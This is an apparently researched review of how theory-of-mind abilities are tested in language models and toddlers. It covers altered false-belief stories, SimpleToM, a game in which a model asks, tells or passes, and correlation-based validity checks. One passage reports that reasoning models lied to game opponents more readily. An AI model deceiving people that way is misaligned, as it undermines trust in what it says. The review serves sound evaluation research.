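| Object moved between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
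| Object moved from the top of one container to another | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Character heard about the move by phone | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without written reasoning, Claude predicted that a man who had just put toys into a shoe box would believe its "Nike shoes" label. When it was asked why, its explanation correctly stated that he would remember the toys. De Haan and colleagues concluded that written reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. Claude's results fit this, but they come from only 14 questions. All of these models are also older than the best ones now available.

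Written reasoning can also raise a model's score on one half of a test while lowering it on the other. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another group's results on reworded Sally-Anne stories, including these scores for OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no built-in reasoning | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
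| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini more often answered as if the character were mistaken, whether or not the character was. A tester who used only false-belief stories would have seen steady progress. More reasoning didn't have this effect on the larger o1 model, which improved from 37% to 49% on true-belief questions between its low and high settings and stayed above 95% on false-belief ones.

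Newer models do well on new stories of a familiar kind. In *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote new stories from examples in a published psychological test, and three people checked them. Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly in 93% of the stories that needed no pictures, compared with 87% for GPT-5.4 and 76% for people. In an experiment from *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave almost 100% probability to the right container in a published false-belief task at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Neither experiment tested transparent containers, so these results provide little evidence about how models handle them.

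### What a failure shows

Every model failed the story in which Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is away. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. It seems to have recognised the plot but missed the change that affected the answer.

However, the story is less clear than Ullman's. Ullman's John looks around the room when he returns, but the new version says only that Adu enters and doesn't know what happened while he was away. He might reasonably head for the chest before noticing the flower on the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues didn't give their stories to people, so we don't know how many would expect this.

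Strachan and colleagues tested 757 people on alterations like Ullman's, and the participants failed on half of them. This is a problem for the rule proposed by Shapira and colleagues, that a model lacks a general theory of mind if it fails even one such task, because many adults would lack one too by that standard.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) spelled out one inference at a time in the transparent-container story to find where GPT-4 goes wrong. GPT-4 got the unmodified story right 20% of the time. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, so GPT-4 probably didn't misunderstand "transparent". Adding that the character looked at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. The longer text doesn't explain this gain, because GPT-4 scored only 27% when the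 added text said she recognised the writing on the label instead.

*Understanding Large Language Models* attributes these errors to poor knowledge of the physical world. But Pi and colleagues point out that knowing that people recognise what they look at is arguably part of theory of mind. Their most helpful sentence also comes close to stating the belief the model was supposed to infer. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could use this information when given it, but not that it could have worked it out alone.

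Altering a story can also draw the model's attention to the wrong detail. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may assume every detail matters. If so, the misleading label would affect the model's answer even when the character can't read it. This error would come from how the model interprets the test, as with children who suspect a trick question.

Hard items also require other abilities. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models often pass short Sally-Anne tests but do worse than people on harder benchmarks, many of which have longer chains of events and more characters. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) uses a task that combines false beliefs with planning. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%. Without the human result, Sonnet's score might look like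 a failure to understand beliefs. To see how much of the difficulty comes from planning, a tester could use a matched task that requires the same plan but involves no beliefs.

### What a success shows

Once researchers publish an alteration, AI companies may train later models on it. Ullman declined to provide a program for generating more alterations for this reason. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included some test questions from BIG-bench, a large public benchmark. Such training can raise scores. When Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on ExploreToM stories, its accuracy on ToMi, an older set of Sally-Anne stories, rose by 27 percentage points.

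Such a gain might reflect a better grasp of beliefs or only practice with similar stories. If models had learned in general that people know about what they can see, they should have improved on both kinds of transparent-container story. GPT-4 got about 20% of the contents stories right and none of the transfer stories. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, three of the four models using written reasoning got full marks on the contents story, but three of the four scored zero on the transfer story.

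This might mean that the improvement was limited to the transparent bag, probably the best-known alteration. But the wording could also explain it, because the contents story states that "you can see what is inside", while the transfer story only describes one container as transparent and the other as an aquarium. A better test would keep the wording equally explicit and use a new situation that requires the same inference, such as a character who sees the move in a mirror or on a camera feed.

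### Writing a test that avoids these problems

In the budget example, the tester can add a screen to the meeting room and vary whether the user learns from it that her file has moved from Drafts to Final. The table shows where three methods would predict she will look.

| Addition to the story | Track her belief | Follow the familiar plot | Name Final if there is a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drafts | Drafts | Drafts |
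| The screen shows the project folder, and she watches her file move | Final | Drafts | Final |
| The screen shows another team's folder, and she watches a different file move | Drafts | Drafts | Final |
| The screen shows the project folder, but she has her back to it throughout | Drafts | Drafts | Final |

The second addition changes her belief, while the third and fourth do not, even though all three use similar words and require the same knowledge about screens. The tester should count the set as passed only if the model gets all four right. Separate questions can check whether the model knows where the file is and what the screen shows. If the model fails only the second story, the tester can spell out the missing steps one by one, as Pi and colleagues did.

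People should answer the same questions as the model. If they disagree about where the user will look, the tester should rewrite the story before using it to judge a model. The tester should also list human and model scores separately for each alteration.

A tester can reduce the risk that a model has been trained on the test by keeping some stories private, including at least one unpublished kind of alteration. Testing a model through a company's website or API reveals the stories to that company, so private stories are safest when used for only one round. A program can generate new ones for the next round.

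The tester should settle the generator's rules before testing and publish them afterwards, together with the stories and answers. Other researchers can then look for ambiguous items and wrong answers. Kosinski published the original tasks, which made it easier for Ullman to find their weaknesses. But once the rules are public, a company can train a model on any number of stories that follow them, so the next test needs at least one new rule.

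## Choosing what to score: answers, probabilities or actions

A tester who has written new stories with sound controls still has to decide which response to score. The tester can ask the model what someone believes, compare the probabilities it gives to different answers, or set it a task in which it has to act on that belief. The same model may do well on one measure and badly on another. A tester can miss an ability the model has by using a demanding measure, or credit it with one it lacks by using an easy measure. Psychologists have argued about both risks in studies of toddlers.

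### An easier question for toddlers

A child who hears "Where will Sally look for her marble?" has to remember what Sally believes, interpret the question, choose a reply and hold back the thought of where the marble really is. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, argue that toddlers understand Sally's belief but can't cope with all these demands at once. When earlier researchers took the object out of the scene, so that no known location competed with the right answer, the youngest children stopped consistently giving the wrong answer but still did no better than guessing.

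Setoh and colleagues also gave children practice in answering. In their picture-book story, Emma finds an apple in one of two containers, moves it to the other and goes outside to play with her ball. Her brother Ethan then takes the apple away. The experimenter asks where Emma will look for her apple, and the child points to one of two pictures of the containers. Earlier in the story, the experimenter shows pictures of an apple and a banana and asks where Emma's apple is, and later does the same with her ball and a frisbee. These questions give no information about Emma's belief, but they let the child practice choosing between two pictures.

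The 144 toddlers in the study were about two and a half years old.

| Experiment | What Ethan does with the apple | Practice | Children who pointed to where Emma left it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes it away | Two questions, two pictures each | 25 of 32 |
| 2 | Takes it away | Two questions, one picture each | 19 of 32 |
| 3 | Takes it away | One question | 19 of 32 |
| 3, follow-up | Takes it away | No questions | 9 of 16 |
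| 4 | Moves it to the other container | Two questions, two pictures each | 7 of 32 |

Only the children in the first experiment did significantly better than chance as a group, although the older half of the second group also passed. In the fourth experiment, where children knew the apple's real location, they did significantly worse than chance. Setoh and colleagues concluded that the standard task requires the same understanding of belief as the infant tests but makes extra demands.

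The main result has replicated well. Sodian, Kaltefleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Continuity in false belief understanding from 33 to 52 months of age*, gave the first version to 75 German children aged 33 months, and 72% passed. They also cite a replication by Scott and colleagues that extended the finding to false beliefs about identity. But only 5% of the 58 German children who took a second false-belief test passed it fully, although some children under three had succeeded on that test before. The dispute is therefore about what the easier test measures.

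*Can processing demands explain toddlers’ performance in false-belief tasks?* (Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson, 2017) suggests that the task measures something simpler than belief. Both practice questions ask where an object is, so a toddler may think the test question also asks where the apple is, and point to its last location. In the first experiment, that is the container where Emma left the apple, so a child who does this gets the right answer without thinking about Emma. The results fit this explanation closely. In the fourth experiment, the apple's last location was the other container, and 25 of the 32 children pointed there, the same number as pointed to the last location in the first experiment.

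Setoh and colleagues answered a similar objection by arguing that children should still follow such a simple rule after less practice, yet those given only one practice question performed at chance. This is reasonable, although children might need two questions to form the habit. A version of the story in which Ethan moves the apple to the other container before taking it away would settle the question, because the apple's last location would then differ from the place where Emma left it, as in the unseen-move trial with the puppet bear.

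Sodian and colleagues tested the children again at 52 months. Those who had passed the easy test were more likely to understand that someone would be wrong about the contents of a Smarties tube (a correlation of 0.28), even after allowing for language and self-control. A rule about an object's last location would not help a child pass the tube test, so this result favours an early understanding of belief. However, passing the easy test did not significantly predict passing a later test about an object's location, which should have been the closer match.

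### When an easier test asks for less

Another way to make the task easier is to replace the question with an action. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts told children about a toy girl who puts her bananas in one of two boxes, then had the children finish the story by moving her. About 80% of three-year-olds took her to the empty box where she had left the bananas, while about 22% of a similar group answered a standard question correctly.

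*Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* (Priewasser, Fowles and colleagues, 2019) repeated this with 73 children aged 32 to 51 months, giving each child both a false-belief and a true-belief version. Of the children who chose a box, 58% were right in the false-belief version and 62% in the true-belief one. On the standard question, 41% were right. None of these figures differed significantly from chance. More than a third of the children did something else with the doll, said they didn't know or did not respond. Only 24 children chose a box in both versions, and six of them were right both times, as expected from guessing. The experimenter never said that the girl wanted her bananas, because that might have drawn children to the bananas' real location. Without that information, a child could sensibly send her anywhere.

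A model's actions don't necessarily measure its tracking of mental states more cleanly than its answers do. In the infant helping study, an infant might also have fetched a toy for reasons unrelated to the adult's belief. *Actions do not speak louder than words* reports that two of three published replications failed for a related task, in which a mistaken adult asks for an object.

A language model might track a belief and still get the answer wrong because it misunderstands the instructions or ignores the required format. In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested this idea on tasks outside theory of mind, including analogies and judgements of grammar. Models did better under less demanding methods, such as comparing the probabilities they gave two sentences instead of asking them which was grammatical. The gap was largest for small models with little training. Today's best models rarely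 have trouble with the multiple-choice format, so this work matters most for small models and for comparisons between large and small ones.

### Scoring probabilities

The least demanding way to test a language model is to let it continue a sentence. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used this method on 41 models whose weights are public. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". The researchers scored it as follows:

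1. They gave the model the passage and read off the probabilities of "garage", the start location, and "fridge", the end location, as the next word.
2. They took the logarithm of each probability. For a word made of several tokens, they added the logarithms for the tokens.
3. They subtracted one from the other to get the log odds: log P(start) − log P(end). A positive number means that the model favours the garage, and a negative number means that it favours the fridge.
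4. They did the same for a version in which David is present when Marta moves the wine. Here the log odds should be negative.

Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10 when David is away, and 0.20 and 0.10 when he is present. The log odds of "garage" over "fridge" fall from log 3, or about 1.1, to log 2, or about 0.7. That is the right direction, and a model that does this consistently is sensitive to what David knows. But it still gives "garage" a higher probability than "fridge" when he has watched the wine go into the fridge, so it gets only half of the passages right. A tester should therefore report both sensitivity and accuracy.

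Trott and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, making 192 passages. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence said "thinks" or "looks for", and which location the passage named first and most recently. Each location appeared twice. With these controls, a model that repeated the most recent location would gain no overall advantage.

After correcting for the number of tests, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew. The best model was 74.5% accurate, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one passage, and the average model was 56.4% accurate. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models separately, and all seven were sensitive. One of them, Mixtral 8x7B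 Instruct, was only 57.8% accurate, so a model can be sensitive to what a character knows even when its accuracy is not far above chance.

The response format explains little of the gap between models and people. When the researchers presented the passages as questions to 21 instruction-tuned models, the models' average score rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, so it shows what smaller models learn from text but does not establish an upper limit for the method.

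It found that both people and models named the start location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", probably because people often say "David thinks" when they suspect David is wrong. Using only "thinks" in a test would therefore raise scores on false-belief passages and lower them on true-belief passages. The choice of verb affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models. A model could pick up the verb's effect from how writers use that one word, but to respond to what the character had seen, it must combine several events in the passage.

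### Why probabilities are not looking times

These probabilities are loosely comparable to looking time, because researchers call a low-probability word surprising and neither measure requires the subject to answer a question.

A toddler's gaze and spoken answer are separate responses, so a child might look at the right place while naming the wrong one. A language model picks its answer from the probabilities it assigns to possible words, so those probabilities are a more detailed measure of the same response. They can show that the right word was a close second, but they can't reveal hidden knowledge the way a separate response could. Activations might reveal more, but they are internal states rather than responses and need their own tests.

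Looking time and word probability also have different sources of error. An infant may look longer because an event is new, or stop looking because of tiredness. A model may give "garage" a low probability because a cellar is a more likely place for wine, or because the sentence could continue with an adjective. The word can therefore be unlikely even when David's action is not. For models that reason in writing, the probabilities before the reasoning starts may also be poor predictors of the final answer. Log odds are best suited to comparing closely matched passages in models that answer immediately.

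### Stating a belief and using it

An assistant that can say what a user believes may still fail to use this when it answers something else. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested the difference with two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps has gone mouldy, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Each story comes with three questions:

- **Mental state:** is Mary likely to know about the mould?
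- **Behaviour:** will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- **Judgement:** she paid for them, so was that reasonable?

Gu and colleagues used language models to write 3,600 stories about ten kinds of everyday situation, including second-hand sales and locked phones. They kept the 1,147 in which three people approved every part. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so a model has to work out, for example, that nobody can see into a closed can. They tested 21 models on questions where guessing would score 50%.

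| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% is far below chance, so it was making a consistent error. It usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she knew what the reader knows. Asking it to think step by step raised its behaviour score only to 62.8%. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her pass. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

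Reminding models of their own answer to the mental-state question helped much more. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on judgement. Both models could often use the information when reminded of it, but did not reliably use it unprompted.

The near-perfect mental-state scores are weaker evidence than they look, however. Every character in *SimpleToM* is unaware of the key fact, so a model that always answers "no" scores 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested, scored 91.8% on the mental-state question, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. A habit of answering "no" is a more likely explanation than a better understanding of other minds. The judgement question is ambiguous, because "reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew or sensible given the facts.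 Both problems may exaggerate the gap between stating a character's belief and using it. Half of the stories should have a character who knows the key fact, for example because Mary has opened the can.

### The ask, tell or pass game

*SimpleToM* still asks the model about a story as an outside observer. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) makes the model a player in the story who can win or lose points. The model and a teammate play against two opponents. The model reads a description of a room in which players put objects into a bag, a box and a basket, move them, and leave or return. It then learns which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point.

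Before the answer, the model can tell a player what a container holds, ask a player what it holds, or pass. Telling and asking each lose half a point, and passing loses nothing. Telling a teammate who has a false belief turns a likely zero into half a point, but telling one who already knows wastes half a point. The deduction can therefore penalise a model that shares information whether or not anyone needs it.

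Ackerman used 26 types of scenario, grouped into four tasks. Each task pairs cases where the model should act with cases where it should pass, so a model that always acts or always passes scores 50%. The last two columns give average scores for seven of the more capable models when required to answer without written reasoning. For the final column, Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of what each player knew or believed.

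| Task | When to ask or tell | When to pass | Story | List of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | The model left the room and others stayed, so it should ask | The model stayed | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Teammate's knowledge | The contents changed after the teammate left | The teammate stayed | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Teammate's true or false belief | The contents changed after the teammate left | The teammate left, but the contents are still what they saw | 64.3% | 97.4% |
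| Teammate or opponent | The exchange would help the teammate | The exchange would help an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

In the fourth task, lying to an opponent also counts as correct if the model knows the contents and the opponent doesn't, because it is unclear whether the opponent would believe the lie.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited through online channels about AI alignment. The people did well on all four tasks, so the game is playable, but ten such volunteers are weak evidence about people in general. Without written reasoning, older models mostly scored near chance. The most recent ones matched people on the tasks about other players, but no model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. Ackerman concludes that models without written reasoning released before mid-2025 fail every task, but GPT-4o, from 2024, scored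 90% on the task about the teammate's knowledge.

With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks, and several matched people at recognising when they didn't know something. Reasoning helped most when the right move was to say nothing. In one case, the teammate left after watching an orange go into the bag, and nobody touched the bag afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 told the teammate about the orange when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it noted that the teammate had seen the orange go in, and it passed.

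Scores on the second and third tasks suggest that six of the seven models used a heuristic. In the second task, a model can score 100% by telling the teammate whenever the teammate ends up outside the room. In the third, the teammate always ends up outside, so the same rule scores only 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3% on both tasks, so it was not following this rule. The other six models scored between 77% and 98% on the second task but between 53% and 63% on the third. Their high scores on the second task are therefore weak evidence that they track the teammate's beliefs.

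### What the control conditions show

A model could fail the game because it can't work out the best move, even if it knows what everyone believes. Giving it a list of those beliefs tests this, because it no longer has to infer them. With the list, the seven capable models did far better on the first three tasks, so choosing a move was not their main problem. Seven weaker models hardly improved, averaging 42.9% on the third task with the story and 50.2% with the list. Their failures in the game are therefore weak evidence about whether they track beliefs.

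Ackerman also kept the stories and replaced the move with a one-word question. Six of the capable models answered correctly 95% of the time when asked whether the teammate knew the contents for certain, and 99.7% of the time when asked what the teammate believed was there. Ackerman scored the second question only where the teammate's belief was false, so a model could also pass by naming the first object put into the container. These answers therefore do not show that the models could tell a true belief from a false one, although the results resemble the gap in *SimpleToM*, where models state beliefs that they then fail to use. The fairest comparison between answers and moves is on the teammate's knowledge, where the questions and the game cover the same cases, and the gap there is small.

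The result on a model's own ignorance needs a similar check. Asking the teammate always nets half a point, while passing earns a full point if nothing has changed. A player who thinks the object is probably still there should pass, even knowing that it might have moved. But the models were right only 61.5% of the time when asked directly whether they knew the contents for certain, so sensible gambling can't fully explain the result.

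A model's moves in a game can reflect its preferences as well as its beliefs about others, so a model that refuses to lie may still track its opponent's beliefs accurately. Models that reasoned in writing lied to an opponent more readily and were better at choosing when a lie would help them. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier versions, possibly because of how the companies trained the models' character.

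### What the load test adds

Ackerman then made the stories harder in two ways. One set added events that changed nobody's relevant beliefs. The other kept the number of events the same but added changes in what someone knew or believed. For instance, while the teammate is away, a player moves an object, which makes the teammate's belief false, and another move makes that belief true again.

Irrelevant events made little difference to models answering without reasoning. Averaged over 22 models, the score on the teammate's knowledge was 68.1% in the basic stories and 70.2% in stories with irrelevant events added. Added changes of belief, however, lowered scores on the tasks about other players. One would expect this pattern from a model that keeps a record of each player's information. It can ignore events that leave the record unchanged, but it has to process every change to the record, and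 without written reasoning it can't write down intermediate results. A model that only checked whether the teammate had left should not be affected by extra moves made in the teammate's absence.

The test is weaker evidence about what the record contains. Making a belief false and then true again usually means moving the important object twice, so the model has to track the facts as well as the belief. A model that was only losing track of the bag's contents would show the same drop in accuracy. Ackerman could separate these explanations by adding the same moves while everyone is in the room and asking what the bag holds. If accuracy fell just as much, the extra load would come from tracking objects. Until someone runs that control, the load test is good evidence against rules that ignore the additional moves, but weaker evidence that the models represent beliefs.

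Models that wrote out their reasoning also did worse with added changes of belief, but irrelevant events affected them too. Ackerman suggests that extra text gives them more chances to make errors in their reasoning. On the task about their own knowledge, they showed no effect from added belief changes, so they may solve it without updating a record.

### Adapting to others and changing their beliefs

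Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's behaviour to that agent. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a model that predicts "rock" passes the literal test, but it passes the functional test only if it plays paper. Ackerman notes that Riemer and colleagues found models did much worse when they had to apply their theory of mind in a repeated game.

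*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tests whether a model can create a belief in someone, whereas Ackerman's game requires it to adapt to a belief that a teammate already holds. The model receives a goal, such as making Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. It can't speak to Liam, but it can send people in and out of rooms and move objects. One solution is to let Liam see the machine in the kitchen, send him out and then move it to the lobby. Harder goals include making one person believe that another person holds a certain belief. The study used 120 goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks.

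For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already come about and asked the model about each part of the result, to compare answering and acting on the same beliefs. On false-belief goals, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of succeeding by acting were about an eighth of its odds of answering all the questions correctly. GPT-5 did about equally well both ways, so not all language models show this gap.

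Sonnet's gap between answering and acting may reflect the difficulty of planning rather than a failure to use beliefs it understood. It could answer the questions one at a time, but its actions had to satisfy every part of the goal together. True-belief goals provide a partial check because they also require planning. When acting, Sonnet had about six times higher odds of success on true-belief goals than on false-belief goals. This suggests that false beliefs added their own difficulty, although arranging for someone to miss an event also makes the plan harder. The 40 people in the study also found false-belief goals harder.

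The people in this simulated world believe what they last witnessed, so a model can create most false beliefs by showing someone an object, sending the person out and moving the object. To succeed this way, the model must track who saw what, but it needs no wider understanding of how people reach conclusions. A tester could make this method fail by giving the person another source of information, such as a camera in the kitchen.

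All of these tasks concern characters or players, and testing whether a model tracks its own user's mental states raises further problems. The table lists the main measures of tracking third parties' mental states and the errors each allows.

| Measure | Why it can miss tracking | What it can mistake for tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question about a belief | The model misreads the question or the required format | A habit of answering "no" or naming the first location |
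| Log odds of two answers | The model needs written reasoning, or prefers a third word | A shift caused by wording, such as "thinks" |
| Prediction of behaviour | The model knows the belief but doesn't consult it | A link between a type of story and its usual ending |
| Judgement of behaviour | The model takes "reasonable" to mean right given the facts | A habit of approving what people do |
| Choice to ask, tell or pass | The model can't work out the best move, or is unwilling to lie | A rule such as telling anyone who has left the room |
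| Actions that create a belief | The model can't plan enough steps ahead | A recipe such as sending someone out before moving the object |

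## Checking agreement across tasks, models and laboratories

Every measure of belief tracking can mislead, but they do so in different ways. For example, a habit of answering "no" would raise a model's score on the mental-state questions in *SimpleToM* but wouldn't help it in Ackerman's game, so that habit can't fully explain good results on both. Agreement between different tests that are supposed to measure the same ability is called convergent validity.

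Researchers usually measure the agreement as a correlation. If 30 models differ in how well they track beliefs, the better trackers should score higher both when they answer questions and when they play the game. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means one set doesn't help predict the other.

Luck lowers the correlation even when two tests measure exactly the same thing. A test's reliability is the correlation between two equivalent versions of it, and it limits how well the test can agree with any other:

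expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.3, should correlate at only 0.3. The correlation disappears if every model gets nearly the same score, as the best models now do on plain Sally-Anne stories.

Two belief tests might also agree only because both reward careful reading, so agreement alone doesn't show that they measure belief tracking. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore pairs convergent validity with discriminant validity, which requires tests of one ability to agree more with each other than with tests of other abilities.

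### Four measures in the same two-year-olds

Children who pass one verbal false-belief task tend to pass others, according to several studies cited by Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018), in *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*. They wanted to know whether the wordless tests agree in the same way, so they gave 66 two-year-olds in Hamburg three tasks that produced four measures:

- **Anticipatory looking:** the children watched the original two-window videos by Southgate and colleagues, including both the seen-move and unseen-move trials.
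- **Helping with a request:** an experimenter indicated one of two boxes and asked for the object inside. Another person had swapped the objects, either while he watched or while he was out. If he had missed the swap, the object he wanted was in the other box.
- **Looking time and pupil size:** in new videos, an actor reached either where she should have expected the ball or where she shouldn't. An eye-tracker recorded how long the children looked and how much their pupils widened.

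The first two measures did not replicate the earlier findings. Among children who had anticipated correctly in familiarisation, 10 of 14 looked first at the correct window when their first test trial was the seen-move version, but only 2 of 16 did so when it was the unseen-move version. We would expect this pattern if children looked where the ball was last. In the request task, 63% of the children wrongly went to the box the mistaken experimenter indicated.

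The other two measures gave some support for belief tracking. Children looked longer, and their pupils widened more, when the actor's reach didn't fit her belief, but only if they saw that reach before the one that did. On the first trial alone, looking times showed no effect of a false belief, but pupils did, widening by 11% at the unexpected reach and 4% at the expected one.

The table shows how the measures correlated when the person in the task had a false belief.

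| Measures compared | Correlation | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation in the original videos and looking time | −0.25 | 21 |
| Anticipation in the original videos and pupil size | 0.11 | 21 |
| Anticipation in the original videos and the request task | 0.18 | 24 |
| Anticipation in the new videos and looking time | 0.01 | 25 |
| Pupil size and the request task | −0.04 | 23 |

Looking time and pupil size correlated at 0.71 among the 22 children who saw the unexpected reach first. But both were measured during the same few seconds of film, so anything that held a child's attention could have raised both. Two other pairs of measures correlated only when the person's belief was true, so those correlations can't be evidence of false-belief understanding.

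These results don't show that the tests measure different abilities. With 24 children, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the true correlation could be moderate. Researchers would need about 85 children for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Anticipatory looking was also too unreliable to correlate strongly with other measures. First looks on the two familiarisation trials correlated at −0.36, so a child who looked the right way on one trial tended to look the wrong way on the other. Dörrenberg and colleagues suspect that children were looking where they had last seen the hand appear.

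Two other studies they describe are consistent with this. Poulin-Dubois and Yott gave 18-month-olds a looking-time task and a helping task, and found neither the original effects nor a correlation between the tasks. Thoermer and colleagues found that early anticipatory looking predicted later success only on verbal tasks in which an object changed location, as it had in the early test. Such a narrow link could come from superficial similarities between the tasks.

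### Comparing scores across many models

The equivalent study of language models would give many models several theory-of-mind tests, along with tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) reports a similar study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. None of the benchmarks tested theory of mind, but the results show what can make two tests agree.

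The way researchers score two tests can influence how strongly their results correlate. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format predicted a higher correlation about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the analysis sorted score formats into just two groups, tests marked by another language model and all others, measuring the same concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. Two multiple-choice false-belief tests could therefore agree partly because both are multiple choice.

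General ability also influences test scores. Model rankings on reasoning tests correlated about as well with rankings on knowledge tests as with those on other reasoning tests. Rankings on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, correlated more with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the question is which of them is strong. A model might answer "John" because it is biased, or because it reasons badly and misses that the text doesn't contain the answer.

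A tester can check whether general ability explains the agreement between two belief tests. Suppose they correlate at 0.8 across models, and each correlates at 0.9 with a general reasoning test. The correlation that remains after allowing for reasoning is:

(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.05

An impressive-looking 0.8 would then be no evidence of a separate ability to track beliefs.

A better design tests each ability with each method. In the budget example, researchers could ask the model what the user believes about her file and which version of it an offline laptop holds. They could also have the model act on each fact, by sending the user a notice or by updating the laptop. If there is a distinct ability to track beliefs, results on the two belief tests should agree more with each other than either does with results on the laptop test that uses the same method.

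*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two theory-of-mind tasks in nine recent models that can read images. In one, a model saw three blocks on a table, with a partition hiding the largest from a person opposite. When that person asked it to move "the largest block", the correct choice was the middle-sized one. In the other task, models described animations of triangles, presented as a grid of still images, and three language models scored how much intention the descriptions attributed to the triangles.

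The rank correlation between the tasks was −0.19, but with nine models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.5, which is too wide to show whether the tasks agree. The block task also did little to rank the models, because Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right block in all 12 scenes and each of the other eight did so in at most one.

The score used for the correlation can also make a model look more like an adult because it did worse. The score is the gap between how often a model correctly said which blocks the person could see and how often it chose the right block. Kimi K2.6 was right about visibility in 5 scenes and chose the right block in none, a gap of 42 percentage points, close to the adult average of about 44. Claude Opus 4.7 was right about visibility in 11 scenes and chose the right block in 1, a gap of 83 points. Zhang and colleagues sensibly advise testers to pair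 tasks and report each score separately, but a correlation needs more models and tasks on which the models differ.

Testing more models strengthens the evidence only if the models are reasonably independent. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so five versions of one model are not five separate pieces of evidence. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole model families, 31 in total, when they calculated their confidence intervals. A set as large as the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested would allow a useful comparison of belief tests if the analysis also resampled whole families.

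### One model in two matching worlds

Agreement within a single language model can also be informative. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, treat a theory of mind as one causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. A system with such a model should apply it the same way to any two situations with the same structure, even if its predictions differ from a person's.

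The researchers built two such situations. In one, the container world, a character named Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. Nine combinations of beliefs, three possible preferences and nine combinations of actual contents make 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 cases. For each case, they asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open and recorded the probabilities of "box" and "basket".

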